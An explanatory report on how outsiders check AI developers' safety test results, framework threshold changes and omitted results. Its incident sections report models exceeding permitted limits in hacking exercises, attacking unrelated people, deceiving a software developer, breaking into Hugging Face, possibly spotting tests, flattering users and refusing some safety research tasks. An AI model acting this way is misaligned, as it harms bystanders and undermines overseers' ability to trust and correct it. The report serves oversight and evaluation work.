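Results on public tests with fixed answers are the easiest to confirm. Anyone can get the questions, the answer key leaves the grader no discretion, and a model needs little elicitation to pick an option. Developers also know that others will rerun the test. Results on most safety tests are harder to confirm because the tests have private questions, require the grader to use judgement, or involve long tasks in which the result depends on the tools and the number of attempts.

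Even close agreement can't rule out a fault that affects both results. If GPQA questions had leaked into a model's training data, the developer and Epoch would have measured the same inflated score. The comparison is good evidence that developers accurately report what they measured, but much weaker evidence that the measurement was sound.

### Dangerous abilities that developers underestimated

The gaps are much larger in tests of dangerous ability, where results depend more on the tester's effort. Stein-Perlman collected several examples in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, all involving models that developers have since replaced.

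Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, and reported a score of 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. In Anthropic's own tests, the newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, and says the company may have had a good reason for this but should have explained it. Without an explanation, readers could not tell that 0.24 might be far below what the model could do.

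Meta used some cybersecurity tests to rule out dangerous hacking ability in a model. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model did not have dangerous abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its tests had not shown it.

Google DeepMind's score for AI research ability is a similar case, except that the company corrected the figure itself. The score rose almost fivefold once the company allowed several attempts.

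When an outsider gets a higher score on an ability test than the developer did, the model is usually more capable than the developer reported. A model can fail because of a missing tool or a badly formatted answer, but it can rarely succeed without the ability unless it has cheated or seen the answers. A lower score is much weaker evidence that the developer overstated the ability, since the outsider may not have tried as hard. A developer's claim that a model lacks an ability is therefore easier to refute than to confirm.

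Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because developers publish too little about elicitation for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore can't show how often developers underestimate their models.

Developers now rely less on low scores to rule out some dangers. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. Once a developer assumes that a model has an ability, weak elicitation can no longer give false reassurance about it, but it can still do so at the next threshold up. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, and that judgement depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities.

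Anthropic's recent judgements have some outside support. The company reports that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own view that the model remained well below the company's human researchers and engineers. METR's agreement is stronger evidence because METR had previously measured a much higher score than Anthropic did on this kind of task.

### One winner from 27 entries

A developer can still choose which result to publish when outsiders run and grade the test. The popular website Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of users, who compare answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

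Although Meta didn't cast the votes, it could choose the variant with the best score. If all 27 variants had been equally good, luck alone would have put the highest score about two standard errors above that variant's true level. The site's operators objected that a developer doesn't treat a rival unfairly by submitting more variants. That may be so, but readers of the leaderboard still need to know how many variants each developer tried.

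Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not how safe a model is, but a developer could do the same thing with a safety test by giving a third-party evaluator several versions of a model and releasing only the report on the best one. Evaluators could guard against this by stating how many versions they received and reporting results for all of them.

### Rivals test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. VentureBeat reported that both companies relaxed the models' external safeguards for these tests.

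Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. However, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the other models tested to cooperate with misuse, and gave detailed help with making drugs and weapons. Models from both companies flattered users and sometimes endorsed harmful decisions.

A company has an incentive to find faults in a rival's model and to avoid finding them in its own. In the antipsychotic trials that Heres and colleagues reviewed, the sponsor's own drug nearly always won. In Anthropic's tests, however, OpenAI's o3 came out as better aligned than Anthropic's own Opus 4. That result is more believable because Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish it.

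But the exercise did not replicate either company's published results, because each company ran its own tests on the other's models instead of rerunning the tests behind the other's system cards. The two sets of tests also weren't designed for exact comparison. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying it was trying to find the worst actions a model might take when given the opportunity, not to measure how often such opportunities arise. A model could therefore do badly in these tests even if its developer's system card was accurate.

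The strongest reason for outsiders to repeat a developer's testing is that two teams will think of different tests. Anthropic wrote that designing test scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", and that no single team could explore them all. A developer can therefore test carefully and still overlook a serious problem, as Anthropic later did.

### Claude Mythos 5 outside its limits

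Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's and better aligned than that of other developers' models. The company also disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through a hacking exercise on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some models went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count for Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive an unrelated software developer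 into accepting harmful code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

With only 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 is roughly 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents used.

The 21% is also not an estimate of what ordinary customers would see, because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Outside testers make mistakes too, and in some runs the institute had misconfigured the task, so that the model wrongly concluded there was no solution within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with faulty instructions. These faults don't fully explain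 the behaviour, because in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, comes closer to checking Anthropic's ranking of its models than the July runs, which were not designed to do so. The institute's researchers wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises in which a model could attack people who had nothing to do with its task. They ran eight models through the exercises, again without the filters, and read the models' written reasoning to see why a model held back when it did.

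| Model | Runs in which it attempted the full attack | Main reason it gave for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
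| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

On these tasks, Mythos 5 was not comparable to Opus 4.8, because it attempted the full attack more than seven times as often. It also did so more often than any of the OpenAI models. The gap with Opus 4.8 may be somewhat exaggerated, since Opus 4.8 frequently reached the limit on how much text it could process and might have gone further with a higher limit. Anthropic's ranking may still be right for the mix of tests it used, but a reader who relied on it would have badly misjudged how Mythos 5 would behave on these tasks.

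Anthropic had already found a similar failing while investigating four separate incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during other hacking tests. The company wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being a simulation and could not be solved within the rules. It has since added such a test, and in September it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low".

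Anthropic also had to revise its first account of those incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated. After more experiments, it concluded that the reasoning was biased towards treating the targets as simulated, despite considerable evidence against this. Its first search for incidents had also missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR's independent review.

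### Why ordinary tests could miss the problem

Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5's answers to questions were a poor guide to its actions. They recreated the worst July run in simulation, paused it before the attack, and added facts to the model's summary of its work so far, such as that the target was a real person. With enough of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. When the researchers let it continue the task, it still attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they had said that attacking would cause harm, so a developer that tests behaviour by asking questions could get reassuring answers from most of them.

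Where a test starts also matters. In Anthropic's own reproductions, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of attempts, according to Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026). That fell to 13% when researchers inserted thoughts about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, and in 5% when it had additional information that the targets were real and the approach was wrong. A short test that ends before the model commits to a plan would miss most of this problem.

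### Better training or better test-spotting?

Anthropic and the institute agree that Anthropic's newer models attack much less often, but they differ on the likely reason. In the reproductions that Radar Digital describes, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model began the attack in 0% to 13% of attempts.

Anthropic hypothesises that changes in training may have helped. When it investigated the four earlier incidents, it found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. It did not find a single root cause of the behaviour.

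Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so they could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs.

The reasons in the table give Anthropic's explanation some support. Its newer models mostly held back because they judged the attack harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly held back because they couldn't find a way to carry it out. But a model that thinks someone is checking its alignment might well also write that the attack is harmful or out of scope. Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, researchers would need to change how strongly a model suspects a test without changing anything else about the model, and see whether the attack rate rises.

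The rate of harmful actions depends heavily on who designed the scenario. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time in a simulation based on one of the earlier incidents, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In the institute's 100 exercises, Mythos 5.1 attempted the full attack in 0.3% of runs. The scenarios and the definitions of a harmful action differ, so the 30% and 0.3% figures are both accurate. But a developer could publish either one, and readers would form very different ideas of the model depending on which they saw.

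OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for Astra. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported an increase. This result is also harder to interpret because Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, in which case the 32% overstates what it would do elsewhere. The institute still recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

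### How selective are these checks?

Outsiders' results matched developers' published scores most closely on a public test with an answer key. Claims about dangerous abilities were less reliable, and in all of Stein-Perlman's examples the developer's testing had failed to bring out the model's full ability. General claims about behaviour are the hardest to confirm, because a model can do well in hundreds of scenarios and badly in one nobody thought of.

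Outside tests of behaviour have not always found problems. UK AISI looked for signs that Anthropic's models would sabotage safety research and found none, although Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in certain research tasks.

These checks are not a random sample, and two kinds of selection affect them in opposite directions. Developers decide who can test an unreleased model or switch off its filters, and they may be more willing to allow this when they expect a good result. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, wrote that the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. This came about a month after the institute published its incident report. The timing looks bad but doesn't establish a motive, and Anthropic worked closely with the institute on the later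 investigation, which included Mythos 5.1.

Critics and journalists, on the other hand, have more reason to write about a failed check than a successful one. Epoch's comparison is the only one of these checks that applied the same test to many developers, and it covered one model from each. Counting the successes and failures here therefore wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how often developers' results hold up.

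No outsider in these cases reran a developer's withheld safety test on the same version of the model with the same items. OpenAI and Anthropic came closest, but each used its own private tests on the other's models. Outsiders have shown that some developers' conclusions were wrong, but they have barely begun to check the private scores that many of those conclusions are based on.

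## Have AI developers changed thresholds or left out results?

Readers can compare published versions of a developer's safety framework to see whether the rules for judging a model have changed, even if they have no access to the model. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its framework between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them with a marked-up copy of the edits. Readers can check these for something like outcome switching in medicine by asking whether the developer made a change before it knew the relevant results, whether it disclosed the change, and whether the change favoured the developer. Omitted results are harder to find because someone has to have seen the fuller record to notice them.

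### A moving threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI research because AI that helps build its own successors could make AI improve faster than people can manage. The October 2024 wording below comes from *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the framework, and the July 2026 wording comes from Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026).

| Version | Main tests for crossing the threshold |
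|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up AI progress |
| March 2025 | The same two abilities, now separate levels with their own safeguards |
| February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress |

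By July 2026, Anthropic's tests no longer included the entry-level researcher threshold. The timing looks bad because Anthropic knew its models were close to this lower threshold before removing it. On February 10, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It replaced the whole framework two weeks later.

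In its favour, Anthropic did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. The old policy would then have required a written case setting out the main risks from a misaligned model and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its determination.

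In April, Anthropic clarified the February wording. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either the improvement in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic said it meant capabilities and that the edit did not significantly change the policy.

The two readings are far apart. Cotra (2026) estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows only with the square root of the work, so doubling or tripling that speed takes about four to nine times as much work.

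A company whose researchers had become twice as productive would thus have crossed the threshold under one interpretation and been far short of it under the other. Anthropic chose the interpretation that makes the threshold harder to reach. That interpretation also measures the danger better, since the worry is about how fast AI improves rather than how productive researchers are.

The detail added in the July version has a mixed effect. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second comparison probably makes the threshold harder to cross, because the fastest stretch is faster than the average. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. But Anthropic can cross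 the threshold when it expects a doubling, even if it has not yet measured one.

Anthropic soon reported that it had met the reworded threshold. In a filing for its stock market listing on November 10, 2026, it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important statement, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

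It is also unclear whose interest the filing served. Meeting a danger threshold is bad news for a company that markets itself as safety-focused, but investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Three months before that filing, Anthropic said in its public risk report that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company also wrote a private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

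In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

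Both wordings are accurate, but a reader can't tell from "less than a factor of 2" whether the company has almost reached its threshold or has a comfortable margin. The phrase covers a speedup of 1.97 times, at which a year of research produces only 11 days less than two years of work at the old pace, as well as a speedup of 1.3 times, at which the shortfall is more than eight months.

The 1.97 figure is also much less precise than its two decimal places suggest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, draws partly on a combined score from many benchmarks. According to Brinsa, that score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The indicator behind the 1.97 may be more or less precise, but if its margin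 of error were similar, the chance that the true acceleration was above 2 would be a little under half. With an estimate of 1.3 and the same margin, the chance would be less than 1%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower the first probability somewhat, but hardly enough to make "less than 2" a safe summary.

A twofold speed-up is also not enough to cross the threshold. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the speed-up in 2025, although it considered its models a key reason the faster pace continued. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. Cotra, who works at METR but neither took part in its assessment nor saw the redacted material, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

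Anthropic's public conclusion in August may well have been right, but readers weren't told the margin or that the company itself thought the conclusion might be wrong. Anthropic knew both when it chose the more reassuring wording. Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding the underlying data, but it's hard to see what a competitor would learn from "roughly two" that it couldn't learn from "less than two".

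The February report had a smaller fault in its section on automated research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey about its models counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's "very low" risk rating based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version.

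### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic's change to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons more clearly favoured the developer. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. By early 2026, the threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

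On May 26, 2026, Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons. To meet it, a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise needed to develop them. Such a model would let a well-resourced team do everything from designing an agent to dispersing it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need.

Anthropic said it changed the threshold to track the danger it is concerned about more closely. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a system card passage in which Anthropic called the new text a clarification of what it had always intended. Anthropic added that its past arguments for why a model fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one.

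That may be true of past models, but not necessarily of later ones. The Next Web reports that in August, Anthropic judged that its models were below the new threshold, while accepting that they might give significant uplift to the kinds of attacker it worries about. A model that provides significant uplift would seem to "significantly help", so under the old wording the company would have found it much harder to conclude that its models were below the threshold.

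Anthropic disclosed the change in a marked-up copy in May and in a section of the August report. It probably knew what its models could do when it made the change, since it already had Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, by April.

There is still a good argument for the new text. "Significantly help" is so vague that two careful people could disagree about whether the same results meet it, while the new version specifies the team, the task and the expert whom the model would have to replace. However, the new version covers only one route to disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls this route a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering it alone. For instance, a model might let existing experts work much faster without replacing any of them.

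Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a developer to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed it if the model is obviously risky but technically below. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. But a threshold used this way mostly reflects what the developer's staff think at the time, which readers could learn without a threshold.

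### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that the document no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement came after early evidence that the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI disclosed the planned rewrite in advance and did not use it to avoid the rating.

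Who applies the framework matters as much as its contents. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that in July, weeks before the Astra decision, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

An earlier change was more convenient for OpenAI. In April 2025, the company stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its framework, after rating several models "medium" in that category. That September, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. Both companies made their changes openly and could give defensible reasons for them, so the direction of a single change is weak evidence about motive. A series of changes that all made thresholds harder to reach would be stronger evidence.

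### Who decided that GPT-5.5 was safe to release?

The argument over GPT-5.5 was about its safeguards, not its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute called it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. OpenAI still released it to the public, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of request.

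OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testing campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not test that version properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked, and that no developer should make this decision alone.

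Transformer accepts that the repaired safeguards may have worked. The objection holds either way, because the only result from an outsider was a failure and the developer itself produced the result that justified the release. A retest of the final version would have settled whether the safeguards worked, and the institute had already done the hard part by building an attack.

Developers have also released models before publishing a system card, or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, only weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. When a card is late, people who use the model from the first day can't consult it. The delay also gives the developer time to see which problems users find before deciding what to report, though neither case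 shows that this happened.

A developer may not publish a system card for a model it never releases. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and had not run the full set of pre-release tests on it. The company did review the model before internal use and at first limited where staff could use it, but according to Mowshowitz, the review was much shorter and consisted mostly of discussions among the people involved.

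### Admissions that hurt the company

The same August report includes several disclosures that Anthropic had commercial reasons to withhold. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

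The change is to Anthropic's credit, but readers can't tell from it how much more worried the company has become. Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, and he would be inclined to say "medium".

The admission about biological weapons is much more specific. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have flagged dangerous conversations.

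When Anthropic found the gap, it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the safety-testing conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is decent evidence that no large-scale misuse took place, but weaker evidence that there was no misuse at all. The staff read only conversations that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they couldn't tell how many harmful ones it missed.

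Anthropic then corrected the February version of its report, which had not considered the contractor platforms. The company now rates the risk its models posed at that time as "low", up from the "very low" it originally published.

OpenAI has made similar admissions. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as one of two developments that led to its new precautions. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

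OpenAI's disclosure that the monitoring was off is more telling than its disclosure of the attack. Hugging Face could have reported a break-in itself, so OpenAI may have had little choice about disclosing the attack, but an outsider was much less likely to discover that the monitoring was off. An outsider was also unlikely to discover the filter gap at Anthropic, since even the company couldn't find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. By contrast, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained an API key and used its models without permission, so that discovery can't be credited to its own checks.

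### How much is still missing?

A developer that admits a serious fault shows that it will publish some bad news, but it may have left out other faults or failed to find them. Mowshowitz found the August report modestly reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

Anthropic disclosed at least one omission from the report. It gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review part of the draft for omissions. The review described that part as candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for removing all mention of an incident that the review ranked among the most informative about the models' alignment. According to the review, the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic printed the criticism and called it fair, but still left the incident out. Publishing the review alerted readers to the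 omission, though a review by the company's own model cannot replace an outside one.

Faults that nobody has found are a bigger problem. Anthropic wrote that discovering the filter gap made it think other, similar issues were more likely. The company also reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three incidents of models reaching real systems. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, then complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test those runs covered, or whether there had been other incidents. The company's first search had missed a fourth incident.

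A second, separate search would give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain unfound, using a method ecologists also use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 10 incidents and another finds 8, with 4 on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 10, so it seems to catch about 40% of incidents. If its 8 incidents are about 40% of the total, there are about 20. Together, the teams have found 14, which leaves about 6 that neither has found.

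The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. If both teams work from the same logs, they will tend to miss the same things, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. Neither team would have found anything in the contractor traffic by searching the normal monitoring records, because the fault that let dangerous requests through also kept them out of those records.

For the same reason, counting admissions is a poor way to compare companies. The Next Web writes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Those rivals may have had no such gap, may never have looked for one, or may have found one and not disclosed it. If readers count admissions, the company that looks hardest and reports most will appear the most dangerous.

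## Can a withheld test set be checked without publishing it?

A developer can withhold its test items and still give outsiders ways to check its results. It can describe the test in detail, show an auditor a random sample of the items, or let someone else hold the items. Cryptography and special hardware can make some of these checks harder to cheat.

### What a developer can describe safely

The most detailed guide to describing a test is STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. Under the standard, a developer reports how many items the test has, how it wrote and checked the grading criteria, and whether it compared an automatic grader with human graders. The developer also reports the model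 version, the active safeguards, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the score. It includes at least one example item and notes whether that item is typical.

The developer can black out the pathogen and the laboratory steps in a dangerous example but leave enough text to show how hard the question is. If a detail is too sensitive to print, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), also suggests explaining how a secret dataset was created and validated, perhaps with made-up examples.

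Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a standard that came out after all three. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, and another 8 were partly met. No report met the other 7. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have proved its conclusions wrong.

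These omissions made the results hard to interpret. Anthropic reported Opus 4's score on 33 private "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test.

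The models are now old, but OpenAI's account of its jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra still lacked basic information about the grader. STREAM would reveal that kind of gap, but it covers only the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet the standard even if its tests are highly flawed.

For tests with repeated attempts, OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If a model breaks into a network in one attempt out of 20 and each attempt costs $10, an attacker can expect to spend about $200 per success, even though the low success rate may make the model look weak.

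### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen and colleagues want developers to publish results from before and after they add safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. The results without safeguards indicate what an attacker could get from the model with a new jailbreak, extra training or a stolen copy.

Developers' practices differed widely when Bowen and colleagues reviewed them in 2025. OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had published results from "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

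Many products now have several layers of protection, so two figures may not be enough. Suppose a model gives useful help with 80% of dangerous requests before it is trained to refuse, 5% afterward, and 0.1% once classifiers screen its answers. A reader who sees only the 0.1% can't tell this model from one that knows almost nothing about weapons.

Publishing the 80% figure might attract some attackers, but they wouldn't learn from it how to get past the safeguards. A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the figure, because the developer doesn't sell the unprotected version. Bowen and colleagues therefore want government institutes to have access to that version.

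### How a cryptographic commitment works

A detailed description is useful only if it is true. With a cryptographic commitment, a developer fixes its test set in advance and can later prove that an item belonged to it. *TRUCE*, a 2024 proposal for private benchmarks, already combined commitments with random checks by an auditor. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a more elaborate system called NoCherry. Applied to a safety test, it would work roughly like this:

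1. The developer adds a random string, called a salt, to each item. Without the salt, someone who guessed a question could confirm that it was in the test.
2. The developer runs each salted item through a hash function, which turns it into a short code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find two items with the same code.
3. Before testing, the developer combines the codes into a single fingerprint and registers it with several independent servers.
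4. A public source of random numbers determines which items the auditor will see. NoCherry uses a network that publishes a new number every three seconds and that no single member controls.
5. The developer gives the auditor those items and their salts. The auditor recomputes the codes, and any missing item counts as a failure.
6. The auditor reads the items and looks for faults such as wrong answer keys.

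Checking the grades requires a second commitment. In NoCherry, the draw comes within about six seconds of the first commitment, so the developer would know before grading which items the auditor was going to see. The developer should therefore also commit to the model's answers and grades after the test, and a new draw should determine which ones to recheck. The auditor can compare the number of items in the two commitments to see whether the developer dropped any.

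A dishonest developer might register several slightly different commitments and reveal only the one whose random sample contains the fewest bad items. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that if 10 of 1,000 items are bad, a random sample of 100 misses all of them 35% of the time. If the developer can choose among five samples, at least one misses all the bad items 88% of the time. To prevent this, the auditor and developer agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name.

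NoCherry needs little computing time and can commit to 100,000 items in 0.2 seconds. The main drawbacks are that checking takes qualified reviewers' time and that the items they see are no longer secret. The software works, but Karamuk and colleagues still describe its use among institutions as an intended deployment.

### How much can 60 items reveal?

Suppose 5% of a test's grades are wrong and an auditor rechecks 60 random items. The chance that all 60 grades are right is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, assuming that the auditor recognises every error and the test set is large. In a set of 300 items, the chance is about 97%.

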